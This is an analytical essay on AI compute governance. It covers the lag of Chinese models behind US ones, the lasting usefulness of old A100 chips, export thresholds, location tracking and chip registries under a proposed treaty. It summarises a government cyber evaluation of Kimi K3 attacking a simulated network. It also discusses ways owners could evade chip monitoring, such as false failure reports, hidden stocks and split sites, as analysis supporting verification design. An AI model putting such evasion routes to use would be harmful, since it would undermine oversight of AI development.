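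A model can quickly lose commercial rank without becoming any worse. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Competitors had released better models, and customers who always want the best would have had reason to leave. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year, but no other model has led for much more than three months.

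Absolute capability matters when a task has a fixed difficulty, because a model that can complete the task will still be able to after newer models overtake it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies, in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

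The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organizations. Against a target whose defenders use the best available models, the attacker's relative standing would matter again. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Some dangerous or useful models need very little computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took 10²⁰ FLOP. A single A100 running at 35% of its peak speed could do that much computation in 11 days. Many domestic services also need little computing power. For example, a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model. An army that uses AI to sort satellite images or translate intercepted messages may not need a frontier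 model either, at least until its opponent learns to fool its current model.

### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. Relative computing power alone would predict a longer average lag. At the growth rates assumed above, a rival with a seventh of the leader's computing power would need about 13 months to reach the leader's current level.

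Estimates for 2026 depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, but by 34 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and because developers can tune their models for public tests.

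More recent figures point to a wider gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months and suggests that it could reach nine.

| Date | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
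| June 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber skills only | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 on trend |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 on trend |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware, possible widening | Up to 9 months |

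Other analysts see the gap closing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost closed. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap on LiveBench, another set of tests, shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. But differences in percentage scores tend to shrink as all models approach the maximum, and only three of the 15 models in that ranking were Chinese. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it may not match the gap in scores. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months and 8 ECI points in early 2026. At the frontier's usual pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

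These lags measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Catching up with today's best American model may take longer. Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about 11 months after its release.

China's best models improved greatly through 2026, but their lag behind the best American models shows no clear trend. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 scored about 156 in July 2026, a gain of 16 points. The best American score rose by about 17 points over roughly the same period, from 143 to 160, so China's relative standing hardly changed.

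This does not show that an aging stock is enough to keep up, because Chinese developers were also buying and renting newer chips. They may also have benefited from American computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in architecture.

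The American rule of November 2026 on remote access will be a better test. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This would be an absolute loss for Moonshot, even though the rented chips would still work and could serve someone else. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that China's ability to train larger models will depend partly on how much computing power developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have. Older chips could therefore become more important to China as its share of the world's computing power falls.

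Relative standing probably matters more to governments than these examples justify. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow its own AI development. None had a clear answer, and she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". By that standard, a country loses whenever its rival progresses, regardless of what its own chips can do.

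### When new models outgrow old chips

The best models keep getting larger, which seriously weakens the argument that a fixed stock keeps its absolute value. The next table shows how many 80-gigabyte A100s are needed just to hold the weights of several models at one byte per weight. Scaling01 gives the sizes of GPT-4 and Kimi K3, and mentions a rumor that Mythos has 10 trillion weights. The size of GLM-5.3 comes from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

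| Model | Weights | A100s per copy | Copies on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | 23 | 434 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | About 120 billion | 2 | 5,000 |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 753 billion | 10 | 1,000 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 35 | 285 |
| Rumored size of Mythos | 10 trillion | 125 | 80 |

These are best cases, because users' conversations also take up memory. Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly halve the number of chips needed, with some loss of accuracy. A laboratory with a single server of eight A100s could then run GLM-5.3 but still not Kimi K3. A large owner could run any of these models, but it would serve the biggest ones more slowly and to fewer people, because each copy would have to span several servers.

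The memory needed for a given level of capability has fallen, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 14 ECI points above the original GPT-4 and needs about a fifteenth of the memory. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. No independent test has confirmed that yet, but the general decline in memory requirements is well established.

The computation for each answer has grown mostly because models read and write more text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights for each token, only slightly more than the 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. But in the simulated network attack, the evaluators let Kimi K3 process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the equivalent of 200,000 answers of 500 tokens. Much of that was probably text the model had already read, which takes less computation to process again, so the true ratio of computation is lower. A few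 thousand agents could still leave little of an owner's fixed stock for other users.

None of this is an absolute loss as long as the owner can go back to the old model. A company that switches its 10,000 A100s from GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3 drops from 1,000 copies to 285, but it gets a better model and can switch back. It has lost something only if the old model no longer does the job. For example, a bank that relies on an old model to find weaknesses in its software becomes less secure as attackers get better models, even though its own chips and model work as before.

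Relative decline can also shrink the stock itself. If customers come to expect long agentic tasks and quick replies, an A100 may eventually earn less than its electricity and upkeep cost, and its owner will unplug it. That point is probably far off in China, where power is cheap and computing is scarce. The A100 could lose software support sooner, perhaps around 2028, and a small company without engineers to adapt new models would then be stuck with its existing ones.

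## What long-lived chips mean for export limits, chip tracking and agreements

Governments that try to limit computing power have to decide how to count chips that are outdated but still work. An old A100 counts differently depending on whether the limit applies to a single chip, to everything a country imports, or to a group of chips that work together.

### Limits on chips, countries and clusters

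The American export limit for a single chip is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The National Law Review also lists a lower limit of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. Neither limit depends on a chip's age or on how many chips are sold. The A100 is still over the 4,800 limit six years after its release. The H20 was under it, so buyers could order any number until Washington added a test for memory bandwidth in 2025. A million H20s would match 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.19 million in memory bandwidth, so a per-chip limit can miss a very large stock of weak chips.

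In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave most countries a quota meant to limit large chip imports. Close allies had no quota, and China, Russia and about twenty others faced a presumption of denial. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, every other country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, or 1.58 billion if it signed an agreement with Washington. The smaller quota equals about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip), which roughly matches the 50,000 advanced GPUs per country in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

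A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, limits clusters instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring for any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100e of arithmetic speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

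| | H20 | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 2,368 | 4,992 | 15,832 | about 36,800 |
| Over the 4,800 limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips in a quota of 790 million TPP | Any number | 158,000 | 49,900 | about 21,500 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft | 13 | 16 | 16 | 6 |

The quota entry in the H20 row reflects a gap in the rule, which counted only chips above the per-chip limit. A quota measured in TPP also understates how useful old chips are for generating text. A country that filled its quota with A100s instead of H100s would get almost twice the memory bandwidth but need far more electricity.

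MIRI's memory test has the opposite effect. Sixteen A100s have the arithmetic speed of only five H100s, yet they use up the whole allowance. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent developers from spreading one illegal training run over many small clusters.

### What the country quota counted

Starting on January 1, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted exports against the quotas, although its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* calls them "installed base allocations", which suggests chips in service. The bureau's guidance explains how a shipment uses up the allocation and mentions no credit for a chip that later fails.

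Over three years, chip losses would hardly have mattered. If a country had imported 49,900 H100s at the start of 2025 and lost 1% to 5% of them a year, it would have between 42,800 and 48,400 left at the end of 2027. The gap between total imports and working chips widens if a government keeps renewing the quota. If a country imports 16,600 H100s every year and each lasts five years, its working stock levels off at 83,000. After ten years, it has imported 166,000, twice the number still working.

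The quota also left out many working chips, because it didn't count chips that arrived before 2025 or those of companies with a special authorization. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defense institute, shows that one type of authorized company could import a cumulative 5.06 billion TPP into a country by 2027. (Its text mistakenly gives "5 million" instead of 5 billion.) That is about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the country's own quota.

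Small orders were exempt as well, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Ten customers that used this exemption in full for three years would have imported more than the entire quota. The official count could therefore have included dead chips and left out exempt ones, and leaving out the exempt ones would probably have caused a far larger error.

None of this was tested, because the rule's withdrawal was announced on May 12, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued interim final rule on export controls*), three days before exporters would have had to comply (PolicyRisk).

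### Fixed limits and moving limits

The 4,800 limit has stayed in place since it took effect in 2022, when the A100 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip. By late 2026, the A100 was three generations behind. A fixed limit therefore keeps restricting chips that matter less and less to a country's relative standing, though they can do as much work as ever.

An export limit that rose with the performance of the leading chip would allow exports of older chips as new ones arrived. If Washington had set the limit at half the leading chip's TPP, the A100 could have been exported once the H100 arrived, and the H100 and H200 once the B200 arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved partway in this direction in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 (57% of a B200's) and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

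Congress has considered a similar design in the AI Overwatch Act. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes an early House version with two thresholds. Exporters would need a license above the lower threshold, and sales to countries of concern would be illegal above the higher one. The version lawmakers prepared for the annual defense bill late that year would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

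Such releases are hard to reverse because the chips last for years. When the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, China kept the A800s and H800s it had already bought, which were equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. If the United States released Blackwell chips in 2028 and they lasted five to nine years, they would keep running until some time between 2033 and 2037, even if a later government reversed the policy.

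A limit meant to prevent dangerous models has to move in the other direction. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given capability falling threefold a year. At that rate, MIRI's cluster limit would have to drop from 16 H100e to about 0.6 (less than two A100s) after three years to hold capability constant. Machines that were legal and unregistered when their owners bought them would then need monitoring.

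The two purposes can therefore conflict. Releasing old chips is acceptable to a government that wants to preserve its lead, but not to one that worries about what anyone could train with them.

### Location checks and the chips they miss

Any of these limits is easier to enforce if regulators know where the chips are. Congress came close to requiring this in late 2026 through the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to keep it in the final package. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century.

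The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Earlier versions set different requirements. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a Senate bill that called for location checks on the chips within 180 days. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not mandate tracking technology or a remote off switch. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic audits, company certifications or signals exchanged with a trusted server.

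This choice matters a lot for old chips, because an auditor can check the serial number of any A100, while a technical requirement may reach only newer models. Either way, the Senate bill's summary covers only chips bound for export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it leaves out a chip that has sat in the same rack since 2021. The act also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

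Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence, its location software, as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that firms outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how audits would verify location.

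The software estimates a chip's position partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The check also requires proof that the right chip answered, since a smuggler could leave another machine behind to reply.

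Tracking can include some chips already in service. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. But NVIDIA lists its service as supporting only the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the A100. The service can also provide cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

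Coverage is small even for newer chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

The same software could also help measure how long chips last. It records temperatures, memory errors and downtime, and Nvidia plans to collect anonymous fault data from users. If Nvidia published how many chips of each age failed permanently, analysts could replace the 1% to 5% estimate with a measured survival curve. But the data would exclude A100s, so it would not cover chips that old for several more years.

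### Growth dilutes old chips without removing them

Suppose every new chip in the world has working monitoring from today, while existing chips have none. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the existing chips will make up about 6% of it after three years. Monitoring would then look nearly complete even if no one had registered any old chips.

Epoch AI's figures put the world's total at about 43 million H100e in late 2026. If it kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 670 million three years later. With 1% to 5% failing each year, 37 to 42 million of the original 43 million unmonitored H100e would still be working then, about 6% of the total.

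| Years after monitoring starts | Unmonitored share if production grows 2.5-fold a year | Unmonitored chips still working if production stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 95–99% |
| 3 | 6% | 86–97% |
| 5 | 1% | 77–95% |

If production stopped on the day monitoring began, every working chip would remain unmonitored until someone found and registered it. If production stopped three years later, the unmonitored share would stay near 6%, falling only as the unmonitored chips failed sooner than the newer ones.

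A halt in production would also lead more owners to repair old A100s and keep them running, as Chinese owners already do, instead of scrapping them to free up power. New chips would then no longer replace old ones, and it is this turnover that lets monitoring of new chips cover nearly all chips in use. But a halt would also limit the total stock of chips, which may outweigh that loss.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will remain a risk even if they soon make up a small share of the total, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This is right for an agreement meant to stop any secret project of a certain size. The share matters more for a government that only wants to know whether a rival could secretly keep up with the frontier.

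The size of the unmonitored stock depends mainly on when monitoring starts. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a one-year delay would raise it from 43 million H100e to about 108 million.

### Registering chips that already exist

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a detailed plan for checking how chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Its owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched the records. To draw that sample, they would need a directory of who owns each chip.

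New chips would enter the directory at the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced processors, so an international body could watch the plants and follow each chip to its buyer. Someone would have to update a chip's entry when it was resold or broke. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the directory during their visits, which would reveal whether an owner had secretly sold a chip.

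For a training run that lasts one month, the number of chips to inspect that month is

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × s),

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q the share of all chips that took part in it, and s the chance that a participating chip saved a fingerprint. Shavit's example of a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would need roughly 3,800 H100s working at full speed for 30 days. Among 10 million H100s, q is 0.038%. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, s is 95%. Inspectors would need to check about 6,300 chips a month, or 77,000 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

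With 43 million H100e in the world, the number of chips to check rises to about 330,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 330 inspectors, slightly more than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take ten times as many.

A training run on old chips would be easier to catch if they were all in the directory, because it would need about three times as many A100s as H100s and a random draw would be more likely to include one. But Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. He suggests permanently attaching each of these to an ordinary processor that can verify its software, though he notes that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The chips left unmonitored set a minimum size for the training runs that his system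 can reliably detect.

MIRI's plan puts much more effort into the existing stock. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Governments would move every cluster above the limit of 16 H100 equivalents into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Chip production could continue under tracking, so the plan would keep some of the chip turnover that a production halt would remove.

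To find undeclared chips, the coalition would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because each side would assume that the other was hiding something. Current smuggling estimates support this doubt. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and the difference would fill about 80,000 clusters at MIRI's limit.

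### Proving that a chip is gone

Chip failures barely affect estimates of a country's computing power, but false reports of failure could seriously weaken a registry. Suppose China registered the 1.82 million H100e estimated to be inside its borders at the end of 2025. If 1% of the chips failed each year but their owners reported that 5% had, about 73,000 H100e of working chips would disappear from the registry in the first year. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's Horinger data center. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training computation in just over eight days.

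Inspectors could not dismiss the report as implausible, since 5% is within the range that fleet data support. Better failure statistics would reduce the scope for cheating, but only physical evidence would eliminate it. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate any single owner who loses an unusually large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition, but a modest exaggeration spread over many owners might not attract attention.

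A stricter registry would remove a chip only after an inspector had matched its serial number and watched its destruction. The inspector should look for the package that contains the processor and its memory, because technicians can replace most other parts. If Nvidia repairs a module and sends it to another customer, the registry should record a transfer. Under MIRI's plan, this would be fairly cheap because inspectors would already be on site when a chip failed.

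Retired chips can create a larger gap in tracking than failed ones. A 100-megawatt site that replaces its A100s with B300s moves about 108,000 working chips, or 34,000 H100e, elsewhere. A sale to another registered owner is easy to record. Stored chips are harder to track because they use no power and send no signals, and their owner could reconnect them years later.

Under a quota, credit for destroyed chips would give owners a reason to cooperate. A country that proved it had scrapped 1,000 A100s would get back 4.99 million TPP, enough for about 135 B200s with the same total arithmetic speed. Owners short of power would like that trade. Without credit, they gain nothing by reporting dead chips, and the official total becomes less accurate.

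### How large a hidden stock would matter

A common objection to registering old chips is that small clusters of them are too weak to be dangerous. This is largely true today at MIRI's limit of 16 H100e. Running at 40% of peak, a cluster of that size would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The memory test would allow only 16 A100s, which would need nearly 16 years.

The next table covers larger hidden stocks. It assumes that an owner has gathered all its A100s in one place and runs them at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. Its power figures include servers and networking but not cooling.

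| Hidden stock (H100e) | A100s | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 3 MW | 29 days | 1.7 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 29 MW | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 317,000 | 294 MW | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

A hidden stock of 1,000 H100e is enough to break MIRI's limit within a month, but it would take roughly 100,000 to threaten an agreement about models the size of Grok 4. Supplying that much compute would take more A100s than ChinaTalk estimates China ever bought. Negotiators therefore need to decide which training runs they want to prevent before they can decide how thoroughly to search for old chips.

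Power use offers some help in finding hidden chips, especially old ones, because an A100 needs about 3.5 times as much electricity as a GB200 system for the same arithmetic. Satellite images were enough to estimate Horinger's 170 megawatts, so a secret site that drew 294 megawatts would probably attract attention. A three-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary factory, and an owner could split 10,000 H100e among ten such sites, though the links between them would be slower.

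Old chips are also more dangerous for running models than for training them. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, for example, fits on ten A100s, which is under MIRI's cluster limit. Shavit warns that anyone can copy a finished model's weights without detection, a problem his system does not address. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, with much more invasive measures. They want an agreement before anyone trains such a model.

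Better algorithms are the most serious problem with waiting for old chips to fail. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden stock that loses 5% of its chips annually can do the equivalent of 2.85 times as much training as the year before. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

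This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips, a step it calls controversial and normally a bad idea. Enforcing the research restrictions would probably be harder than finding data centers, because researchers need no unusual buildings or power supplies. The restrictions would also have to work almost perfectly, because if 5% of chips failed each year, algorithmic progress of just over 5% a year would keep a hidden stock as capable as it was at the start.
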